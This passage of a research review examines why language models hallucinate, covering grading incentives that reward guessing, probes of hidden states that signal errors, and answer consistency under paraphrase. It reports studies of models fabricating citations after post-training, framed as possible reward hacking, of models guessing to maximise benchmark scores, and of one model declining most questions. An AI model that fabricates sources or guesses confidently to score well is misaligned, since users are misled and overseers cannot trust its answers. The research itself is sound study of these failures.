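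To see whether such grading would change which methods look good, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of early 2026. The model answered each SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. The questions did not mention any penalty. These are the average scores, first without a penalty and then with one point off for each error:

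| | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 1 and safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard raised every model's penalised score but lowered its accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt did state the grading rule, the safeguard helped under every penalty, including zero. The zero-penalty result is less impressive because the model used a different method there, choosing the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

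Stating the rule was not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 in the prompt, all four models abstained more often, but without the safeguard they still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing.

### Whether hallucination is avoidable

Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations "are inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have only been pretrained. Their counterexample to the claim that all language models must hallucinate is a database of answers with a calculator added, much like the stored list of capitals described earlier. Their theorem implies that a language model that behaved this way would have a large δ, so it would no longer reproduce the distribution of its training text. They don't consider this a problem, since post-training is meant to change how a model writes.

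Kalai and colleagues disagree with the impossibility proofs mostly because they count abstention as a valid response, which Xu and colleagues' formal definition does not allow. Kalai and colleagues think a model should abstain when no computer can answer the question.

The claim that hallucinations are avoidable is weaker than it sounds, though. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical findings that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. A useful assistant has to go beyond a fixed database, and their argument does not show how far an assistant can go before it starts to make mistakes it cannot recognise.

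### How much of the guessing comes from grading

The lower bounds apply to base models, which few people use. For the chatbots people do use, the argument shows only that guessing would maximise a test score, not how strongly the pursuit of test scores has shaped these models.

Naboulsi (2026) looked for that influence in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* by comparing models before and after post-training. The study tested twelve versions of open models on 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Asking for citations also raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models.

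Those figures are consistent with the view that post-training rewards answers that look well supported. But Naboulsi predicted before the experiment that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it did not. Instruction-following could explain the other results, because a model that has learned to follow instructions will supply citations on request whether or not it has any. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", and proving it would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. Experiments that reward abstention come closer to this.

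Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive view. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current chatbots, must always produce a continuation and has no representation of what it does and doesn't know. They say training can teach it the words "I don't know" but not when to use them. They report that an external checker prevented every false answer in their tests by comparing claims with a structured body of facts and forcing the model to abstain when a claim failed. This shows that an outside check can work, but leaves open whether training could achieve the same result.

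Models that must always produce a continuation can still abstain, since "I don't know" is a continuation. A more serious objection is that models have no signal of their own ignorance. If so, penalizing errors could make them abstain more often but couldn't teach them when to abstain. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found such a signal in ten small open models. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its score for the most likely token to begin an answer with its score for the most likely token to begin an abstention. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the difference between these scores identified the answerable one about 81% of the time on average. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

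That counts against Ackermann and Emanuilov, but not decisively, because the unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or came with a passage that left the answer out. It is probably easier for a model to detect that a passage lacks a date than to detect that it never learned a stranger's birthday.

### Ordinary users

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. They suggest that tests without a stated confidence threshold could still measure whether a model judges the stakes for itself, since a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry may do much more harm than one about an acronym. But their experiments change only the prompt and the scoring, so they cannot show whether a model trained with stated thresholds would abstain sensibly when nobody states one.

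Users may also prefer an answer to a refusal. GPT-5-mini declined to answer almost two thirds of the SimpleQA questions, which many people would find tiresome even though it avoided many errors. If the people who compare responses during post-training feel the same way, they will keep rewarding guesses even after every benchmark has changed its rules. The incentive view would then be right about why models guess but too optimistic about how much new benchmark rules would help. Kalai and colleagues could reply that a model can also say that it is guessing, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user means. They acknowledge that their scoring scheme does not yet handle such replies.

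### Contradiction and drift

The incentive view explains much less about the other failures. It accounts for some inconsistency, because a model that guesses at a birthday three times may well give three different dates. But ordinary grading does not reward that inconsistency, since a guessing model scores best by repeating its most likely answer. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and those probabilities are accurate, always choosing the first is right 60% of the time, while drawing at random according to the probabilities is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

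The theory also has no penalty for disagreement between answers, because it treats each response separately. A response that names both Canberra and Sydney as Australia's capital contains a falsehood, so it counts as an error. If a model answers Canberra to one wording of the question and Sydney to another, that counts as one right answer and one error. The theory doesn't explain why a model that knows the capital would get it wrong when the wording changes, since the model had no need to guess.

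The theory fits drift even less well. Suppose a user asks for day trips that start from Canberra, and after twenty messages the model suggests trips that start elsewhere. The instruction is still in its context window, and there is no question the model should have declined to answer. One could count such responses as errors, and the general theorem would still hold, but guessing under uncertainty would not explain why the model stopped following the instruction.

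## The view that models know more than they reliably say

A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital may never have learned that the capital is Canberra, or it may have learned this but failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues call the first case an empty shelf and the second lost keys, and they think the second now causes most factual errors in the best models. Other researchers claim that a model's hidden states often contain a signal that its answer is wrong, even when the answer sounds certain. The two claims need separate evidence, because hidden states could signal that "Sydney" is doubtful even if the model never learned "Canberra".

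### Facts that models store but do not recall

Calderon and colleagues tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the preceding text, either by finishing the sentence or by answering a question. They counted a fact as known if the model answered four questions about it correctly without that text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. The models failed to recall 26–34% of them without written reasoning and 11–12% with it.

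Rare facts were the hardest to recall, while rewording alone made no significant difference. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and recalled 84.6% of those stored facts. For the least visited fifth, it had stored 94.5% and recalled 63.3% of those.

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would be counted as storing 99% of the facts and knowing only 66%, even though the tests were equally hard. Answers about the same fact are not independent, so the definitions create a smaller gap in practice.

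The effect of reasoning is better evidence. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but failed to recall, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. These facts need no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored. A sceptic could reply that facts which fail both storage tests are harder in every way.

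### Reading hidden states with a probe

Researchers who can open a model up have a more direct method. They run it on many questions, save the hidden state at one layer and position, and record whether each answer was right. They then train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the result from the hidden state alone. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use one of the simplest kinds:

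$$\mathrm{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad w=\mu_{\mathrm{right}}-\mu_{\mathrm{wrong}}$$

Here *h* is the hidden state for a new question, the two averages on the right are over the hidden states before right and wrong answers, and *μ* is the midpoint between them. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. If the averages are (4, 2) for right answers and (1, −2) for wrong ones, then *w* is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (2.5, 0). A new hidden state of (3, 1) scores (0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 1.1. The score is positive, so the probe predicts a right answer.

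Three teams made such probes popular in 2022 and 2023. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's hidden states. Collin Burns and colleagues searched, without labels, for a direction in the hidden states that gave a statement and its negation opposite truth values. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that a single direction often separates true and false statements. However, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) describes how negating the test sentences reduced Azaria and Mitchell's probe to chance accuracy, and how the method of Burns and colleagues turned out to detect whether a sentence contained a negation.

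Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore tested their probe on new topics. They trained it only on trivia questions and read the hidden state before the model had written anything. Their measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. The table shows the range across six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights, next to a classifier that saw only the text of the question and to the confidence that the models stated when asked:

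| Test questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| School mathematics | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the text of the question was a better predictor than the probe for five of the six models. On new factual topics the probe usually did better, which suggests that it measured something about the model and not just about trivia questions. It was close to useless for mathematics. Some models answered "I don't know" without being asked to, mostly on questions that the probe scored very low.

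In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's internal state can be used to identify the right answer, not just to detect doubt. They drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then compared a probe with scores based on the model's own token probabilities, counting how often each ranked a right answer above a wrong one.

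In one example, the question put to Gemma 2 was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012, perhaps because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Two of the candidate answers were correct, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Token probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

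Across all questions, the probe scored on average 40% higher than the best alternative, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because Gekhman and colleagues trained only the probe on labelled answers to similar questions.

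### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Some of the uncertainty in a model's hidden states seems to depend on whether the model recognises a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. One direction was active almost only on known names such as LeBron James, and another almost only on unknown ones such as Wilson Brown, an invented player.

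Ferrando and colleagues also experimented with changing these signals. When they added the "unknown" direction to the hidden states of the two-billion-weight chat model, it refused nearly all of their questions about unknown names, and even one about a famous player. When they added the "known" direction, it invented facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. These additions were about twice as large as the hidden state, so they might produce behaviour that the signal does not normally control. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model is therefore a better test, and it also made refusals much rarer. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

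The dictionary came from the base model, so post-training apparently connected an existing signal to the words "I don't know". It may therefore not have to teach a model from scratch to recognise what it doesn't know. But a model that recognises an author's name may still not know a particular fact about her, such as who published her first novel.

### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen and colleagues studied why a model answers an unanswerable question even when its hidden states contain a signal that it should abstain. Each layer of a model has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. Each head and MLP adds its output to a running total, so researchers can estimate how far each one pushed the model towards answering or abstaining.

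To find the parts that mattered, Nguyen and colleagues gave about 80 candidate parts of each model a gate that could be set anywhere from off to fully on. They first trained the gates to favour answering answerable questions and abstaining on the rest. They then pushed every gate open and pushed every gate shut, and identified the circuit from the gates that stayed shut in the first case or open in the second. The circuit contained a median of 5.2% of the attention heads and MLPs across ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families.

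Nguyen and colleagues call the parts whose gates stayed open commitment-promoting and those whose gates stayed shut abstention-promoting. Commitment parts tend to come in earlier layers. On their account, a leaning towards an answer builds up early, and the correction comes too late and is too weak to reverse it. Tripling the output of each kind of part had these average effects:

| | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
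|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Abstention parts tripled | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Commitment parts tripled | 41.8% | 21.0% |

The models became more or less willing to answer, but no better at telling which questions they should answer.

Removing parts gave results that fit the account less well. Nine of the ten models abstained less often without their commitment parts, although the account predicts that they would abstain more. On average, 31.7% of questions switched from abstention to an answer, and 3.4% switched the other way. The removal also lowered the AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for removing the same number of random parts. The commitment parts evidently also help a model detect unanswerable questions, so their name describes only some of what they do.

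The circuit was still useful for deciding when the model should abstain. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to make this decision from the circuit's activity. The share of correct decisions rose from 69.2% to 81.4%, and the share of answerable questions declined fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar network that used random parts outside the circuit made only 69.4% of decisions correctly. On two new datasets, using the circuit improved decisions for every model, by 6.9 percentage points on average. But an existing detector that uses ordinary hidden states reached 79.2% on the original datasets, so most of the gain was available without finding the circuit. None of these experiments examined wrong answers to answerable questions, where knowledge that a model has but fails to express would matter most.

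### Why a readable signal may not be knowledge

Hidden states contain a great deal of information about the text, so a probe that uses them to predict errors may simply have learned which questions are hard. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this possibility on hidden states from early in a model's reasoning, before it had stated an answer. Once the baseline included question difficulty, hidden states added little to predictions across different questions. They could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty cannot explain.

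Badly built tests create other shortcuts. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) scored 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular hallucination test, by comparing only the wording of the answers, without using any data from inside a model. They then tried 22 detection methods on answers that models had written freely. Only two, both probes trained on labelled examples, reliably beat chance on one such test, with an AUROC of about 0.91. On another, which checks answers against supplied documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

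A probe can also learn the wrong property. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), most earlier truth probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on one dataset, but nearly all fell below chance on a test designed to separate truth from compliance. They had apparently learned to detect whether a model was following instructions.

Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove such shortcuts. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was accurate. Right and wrong answers came with each word equally often, so the length of an answer alone did not help the probe. In three models with two to three billion weights, the probes scored 0.69–0.76 on trivia and 0.57–0.74 on two datasets not used in training. They beat ordinary probes in five of the six tests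 on those two datasets.

Balancing the labels doesn't fully remove the shortcut, however. If 70% of short answers are right, a probe that detects both a short answer and the word "True" can predict a match and be correct 70% of the time. The transfer to new datasets is therefore more convincing evidence than the balanced labels.

Probes may also work less well on reasoning models, which now include most leading systems. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicted success from hidden states before the model began to write. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, used high reasoning effort, a linear probe scored only 0.64 and a more flexible one 0.76. But flexible probes may combine information that the model itself never puts together.

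A model that has learned a false pattern well may also process it just as it processes a fact, so there may be no internal sign of doubt for a probe to detect. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that probes and other detectors became much less precise as misleading correlations in the training data grew stronger.

### What better access should achieve

If many errors occur because a model fails to retrieve knowledge it has stored, better access to that knowledge should reduce them, even without new facts. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by picking, from each set of 1,000 answers, the one that the probe scored highest. Average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, and would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. The probe found some unused knowledge, but most of the errors remained. In the leading models that Calderon and colleagues tested,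 written reasoning helped far more than the probe had.

Flouro and Chadwick (2026) make the prediction explicitly in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, saying that removing redundant pathways can improve "reliability without adding knowledge". When they removed about a third of the weights from a small model (0.6 billion weights), its agreement with itself across paraphrases rose from 23.8% to 55.9%. In a separate test on factual questions, agreement fell from 44.0% to 23.2%. The pruned model also repeated that the largest planet is the sun. Its gain in agreement in the first test is therefore poor evidence of better access to facts.

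The view also predicts that access to stored facts will matter more as models grow. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had neither stored nor worked out by reasoning fell from 85% at one billion weights to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors. For models that have already stored nearly everything in Wikipedia, further training on the same facts should help mainly by making them easier to recall. For a fact that never appeared in the training text, such as a person's birthday, the model needs either a search engine or the ability to abstain.

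## Whether a reworded question gets the same answer

In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues published an early benchmark of consistency under paraphrase. The models of that time filled in a missing word in a statement, and they often chose a different word when the researchers reworded the statement. Melanie Sclar and colleagues later reported that changes to a prompt's format alone could change a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Many researchers concluded that sensitivity to wording is a basic weakness of language models, but some of the measured inconsistency may arise because grading software fails to recognise the same answer in different words.

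### Graders that miss correct answers

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported inconsistency comes from the tests. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each benchmark. A template is the text around a question that tells the model how to answer. The templates differed in their instructions and in details such as whether letters or numbers marked the options, but the questions stayed the same. All models used greedy decoding.

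The usual grading method for multiple-choice tests compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed options and counts the most probable one as its answer, regardless of what the model would write. Suppose a model would reply "The capital is Canberra", but the software checks only the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token. All four may be tiny, and the most probable letter may not be the one for Canberra. Hua and colleagues compared this method with an LLM judge that read the whole reply.

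The difference was largest for Gemma-2, an open model from Google, on the science test ARC-Challenge. Under the usual method, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Blind guessing among four options would score 25%. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 percentage points. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

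The grader does not have to be a language model. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, Hua and colleagues graded answers with a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and rankings were about as stable as with the LLM judge.

Crude matching can also distort measures of agreement. Flouro and Chadwick call theirs semantic stability. For each question, they take the share of paraphrases that received the most common answer, and they average this share over all questions:

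$$\mathrm{SS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\frac{\max_a n_a(x)}{k}$$

*N* is the number of questions, *k* is the number of paraphrases of each, and *n* with the index *a* is the number of paraphrases of question *x* that received answer *a*. If ten paraphrases get "Canberra" six times, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" once, the question scores 0.6. A model with 0.6 billion weights scored only 0.296 on school mathematics, but Flouro and Chadwick note that its answers came in different formats. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore have come from writing the same number in different ways.

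### Stable averages can hide changing answers

A model's average accuracy can stay stable across templates even when its answers to individual questions change. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and for 200 of them a separate coin toss for each template decides whether the model is right. Its accuracy would have a standard deviation of only about 0.7 percentage points across templates, because the gains and losses nearly cancel.

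Hua and colleagues found the same pattern when people graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions received the same grade under every template. The share was 88% on SimpleQA and 52% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. On ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's average barely moved, 14% of the questions received different grades.

Two different wrong answers can also receive the same grade. The SimpleQA sample used GPT-4.1-mini, which gets only about 16% of SimpleQA right, so most of its agreement there probably comes from questions it never got right.

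In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with reworded questions from two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following hints such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a polite tone". A program discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a second model checked that each version implied the other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic check on 92–98% of them, depending on the benchmark.

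The models answered with greedy decoding. Each answer to a factual question counted as right, wrong or an abstention, and each answer to a mathematics problem as right or wrong. Faghih and colleagues then computed several measures, including:

- **Mismatch rate:** the share of questions where the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across all wordings.
- **Conflict rate** (they call it non-determinism): the share of questions with at least two different results among their wordings.
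- **Best-case accuracy:** the share of questions that the model gets right in at least one wording.
- **Strict accuracy:** the share that it gets right in every wording.

Average accuracy across the wordings was usually within five percentage points of accuracy on the original questions, and never more than 7.3 points away. The mismatch rates were often much larger:

| | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
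|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 9.1% | 21.9% | 17.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 15.0% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| Qwen-3 32B with written reasoning | 20.5% | 9.5% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9% | 9.1% | 3.1% | 4.9% |

The smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, had the highest rate, at 23.3% of 129 problems. It solved 76 of them in their original wording. Judged by its most common result across wordings, it failed 18 of those 76 and solved 12 of the other 53. Its result therefore changed on 30 problems, but its total fell by only six.

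The same model had the highest conflict rate, 47.6% on GSM8K. Other figures in the paper imply a rate of about 65% for this case, so the conflict rates are only rough, but the mismatch rates fit the paper's other figures.

On factual questions, a mismatch can be a change between a wrong answer and an abstention. Qwen-3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 21.8% on SimpleQA but answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, and nearly all its mismatches were of this kind. For GPT-4.1, about nine of the 13.9 percentage points of mismatch were changes between a right answer and either a wrong one or an abstention. Changes between a wrong answer and an abstention still matter to users, because one wording gets a falsehood and another gets "I don't know". But they reflect inconsistency about when to guess, and the model may not have known the answer under any wording.

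An earlier study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), used multiple-choice questions, where abstention is not an option. It gave 34 models the original and five paraphrases of each question from six benchmarks. On average, a model gave at least two different answers across the wordings of 15–30% of the questions. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, but their ranking hardly changed. Among models with more than 15 billion weights, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent (a correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models, the correlation was negative (−0.51).

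Lunardi and colleagues could not fully explain why the most consistent small models were so often wrong, but their accuracy figures suggest a reason. The six weakest models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, all between 22% and 27%, as one would expect if they chose the same option number whatever the question was. Such a model would be perfectly consistent, but only because the question had no effect on its answer.

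### Paraphrases that change the question

Faulty paraphrases may account for some of this inconsistency. In Faghih and colleagues' experiments, every model lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points of average accuracy on GSM8K. GPT-4.1 lost 4.3 points and Qwen-3 0.6B lost 4.4, although GPT-4.1 is far better at mathematics. The weaker model would probably have lost more if the models were at fault, so the similar losses across all models suggest that some paraphrases dropped a number or changed the problem. The human reviewers disagreed with the automatic check on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs.

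Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. The mismatch rate fell from 2.7% to 1.35% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, but rose from 17.7% to 18.8% for Qwen-3 0.6B. Faulty paraphrases therefore seem to explain much of the strong models' inconsistency on this test and almost none of the weakest model's.

Strict accuracy is especially vulnerable to faulty paraphrases, because one is enough to fail a question. The GSM8K questions had an average of 8.4 paraphrases each. If one paraphrase in 20 were faulty, and the faults fell at random, about 35% of the questions would have at least one. Faghih and colleagues give two different values for GPT-4.1's strict accuracy on GSM8K, 70.0% and 87.2%. Faults at that rate could account for even the lower value.

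They describe their results as a lower bound on inconsistency, since real users phrase questions in more varied ways. That is reasonable as far as the range of wordings goes, but faulty paraphrases inflate the estimate.

### One right answer in several tries

Faghih and colleagues also argue that a model must have the relevant knowledge if it answers even one paraphrase correctly, because a lucky guess is very unlikely when the model can write anything. A question about a capital, for example, has thousands of cities as possible answers.

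But a model asked for a capital rarely guesses among thousands of cities. If it has narrowed the answer down to five equally likely cities, it has some knowledge but doesn't know the capital. Each guess is right 20% of the time, so in six independent tries it will be right at least once 74% of the time (1 − 0.8⁶). If it guesses a stranger's birthday from 365 possible dates, it will be right at least once in six tries only 1.6% of the time. One correct answer is therefore strong evidence that the model knows a birthday, but weak evidence of knowledge when only a few answers are plausible.

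GPT-4.1's results suggest that many of its successes are of this weaker kind. Of the TruthfulQA questions that it did not get right in their original wording, it answered 44.8% correctly in at least one wording, but its most common result was right for only 13.5%. On SimpleQA the figures were 20.4% and 7.2%. A model may still have stored a fact that only an unusual wording brings out. To show this, researchers would have to compare several paraphrases with the same number of randomly sampled answers to one wording. If the paraphrases produced no more successes, the rewording would not have brought out any stored facts.

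To recover the supposed hidden knowledge, Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase each SimpleQA question themselves before answering. Six of seven models gave more right answers, but most of them also gave many more wrong ones:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original prompt | 9.2% | 39.5% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5, own paraphrases | 12.3% | 68.2% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1, original prompt | 39.4% | 50.0% | 10.6% |
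| GPT-4.1, own paraphrases | 41.8% | 50.2% | 8.0% |

GPT-3.5's share of right answers rose by about three points, but its share of wrong answers rose by almost 29, so the main change was that it guessed more often. GPT-4.1 did improve slightly. GPT-4o was the only model whose share of right answers fell, from 20.9% to 18.4%.

### Adding a neutral sentence

One way to avoid faulty paraphrases is to leave the question alone and change what comes before it. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a sentence on the same topic in front of each question, chosen so that it gave no hint of the answer. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they added that an artist might release an EP in any year. They call the stability of the answers cross-contextual consistency:

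$$C3(x)=1-D\big(P(Y\mid x),\,P^{E}(Y\mid x)\big)$$

Here *P*(*Y* | *x*) is the distribution of the model's answers to question *x* alone, and the version with *E* is the distribution when neutral sentences precede the question. *D* is a distance between the two distributions, scaled from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated it by randomly sampling 30 answers from each distribution.

Under this definition, a model that outputs "Canberra" half the time and "Sydney" half the time, with or without the extra sentence, scores a perfect 1 even though its answers vary, because the two distributions are identical. Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler score, the average agreement between answers from the two conditions, which would be only 0.5 for that model. On SimpleQA, the simpler score predicted correctness almost as well as the original.

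To see how well consistency separates the questions a model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong, they computed AUROC, where 0.5 means no link. The table gives averages over 16 models, next to a simpler score based on agreement when the same question is asked repeatedly:

| | Cross-contextual consistency | Repeating the question |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 |
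| FActScore (biographies) | 0.873 | 0.858 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.823 | 0.792 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 |
| MMLU High School Statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 |

Changing the context helped on every test, but repeating the prompt unchanged was nearly as informative on most of them. Much of the instability associated with errors therefore occurs even when the prompt stays the same.

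Wu and colleagues also report that their score outperforms agreement across paraphrases, but their figures for paraphrase agreement look unreliable. On SVAMP, the paraphrase AUROC is exactly 0.020 below the repetition AUROC for every one of the 16 models. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce the same gap for all 16.

### When the meaning does change

Small edits can also change what a sentence means. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made such edits to 30 descriptions of moral or immoral acts. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, and collected ratings from people and from language models. These are some of the average ratings before and after the change, where negative numbers mean that the act is immoral:

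| Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour → on an elderly mosquito | −2.4 → 1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself → before buying food for one's children | 2.6 → −0.3 | 3.7 → 3.8 |
| Breaking a wounded fighter's hand to gain information → taking his hand to gain information | −2.3 → −1.2 | −3.9 → −2.6 |

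In the first three cases, people's ratings changed a great deal, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed. In the last case, the model's ratings changed slightly more than people's. Schröder and colleagues also found notable differences between human ratings and those of CENTAUR, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments.

These sentences are strange, and a model might reasonably take "shave" for a misprint of "shame". Moral ratings also have no correct answers to check against, and people disagreed widely about many of the edited versions. A factual question, such as asking for Australia's capital in 1920, would be a clearer test. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when it was new, so its ratings are weak evidence about today's leading systems.

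People are not perfectly consistent either. Survey researchers have known since the 1940s that more Americans would "not allow" certain speeches than would "forbid" them, though the two have the same effect. But that finding concerns opinions, and a person who knows Australia's capital will seldom change their answer when the question is reworded. For a fair human baseline on factual tests, researchers would give people the same paraphrases as the models and include questions the people are unsure about.

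### Newer models and other languages

Consistency appears to be improving, at least on the statistics test. Wu and colleagues plotted 26 models by release date, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that newer models had higher cross-contextual consistency. They plotted this trend only for the statistics test, where their consistency score has the weakest link with correctness and where models gave stable wrong answers to many questions. The trend therefore doesn't show that the newer models' consistent answers are more often right.

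In tests of more recent models by Calderon and colleagues, rewording made no significant difference to recall on average, though answers to single questions may still have changed. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA fell ten points when it abstained whenever two answers to the same question disagreed. So on about one question in ten, it gave a right answer and a conflicting one without any rewording. Researchers testing paraphrases on such a model would have to find more disagreement than that before attributing it to the wording.

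Translating a question also rewords it, and is probably a harder test than paraphrasing it in English. A fact may appear in thousands of English texts and hardly any Swahili ones, so a model could learn it well in one language and poorly in the other. Jirui Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that larger multilingual models were more accurate on facts in most languages but no more consistent between languages. Those models are now old, and greater accuracy in every language should itself remove many disagreements. The remaining gap matters most to people who use a chatbot in a language with little training text. Faghih and colleagues raise the related concern that, within English, sensitivity to wording may disadvantage people who are less fluent or who write in a dialect.

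### Training on paraphrases

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained three small models to restate each multiple-choice question, write a paraphrase of it and check that both versions led to the same option. The test used three wordings of each question and eight orders of the options. Choi measured how much a model's accuracy on a question varied between the three wordings, then averaged the standard deviations and took the negative logarithm to base 2. The table converts these scores back into average standard deviations, in percentage points, so lower numbers mean greater consistency:

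| | Accuracy before → after | Variation before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 |
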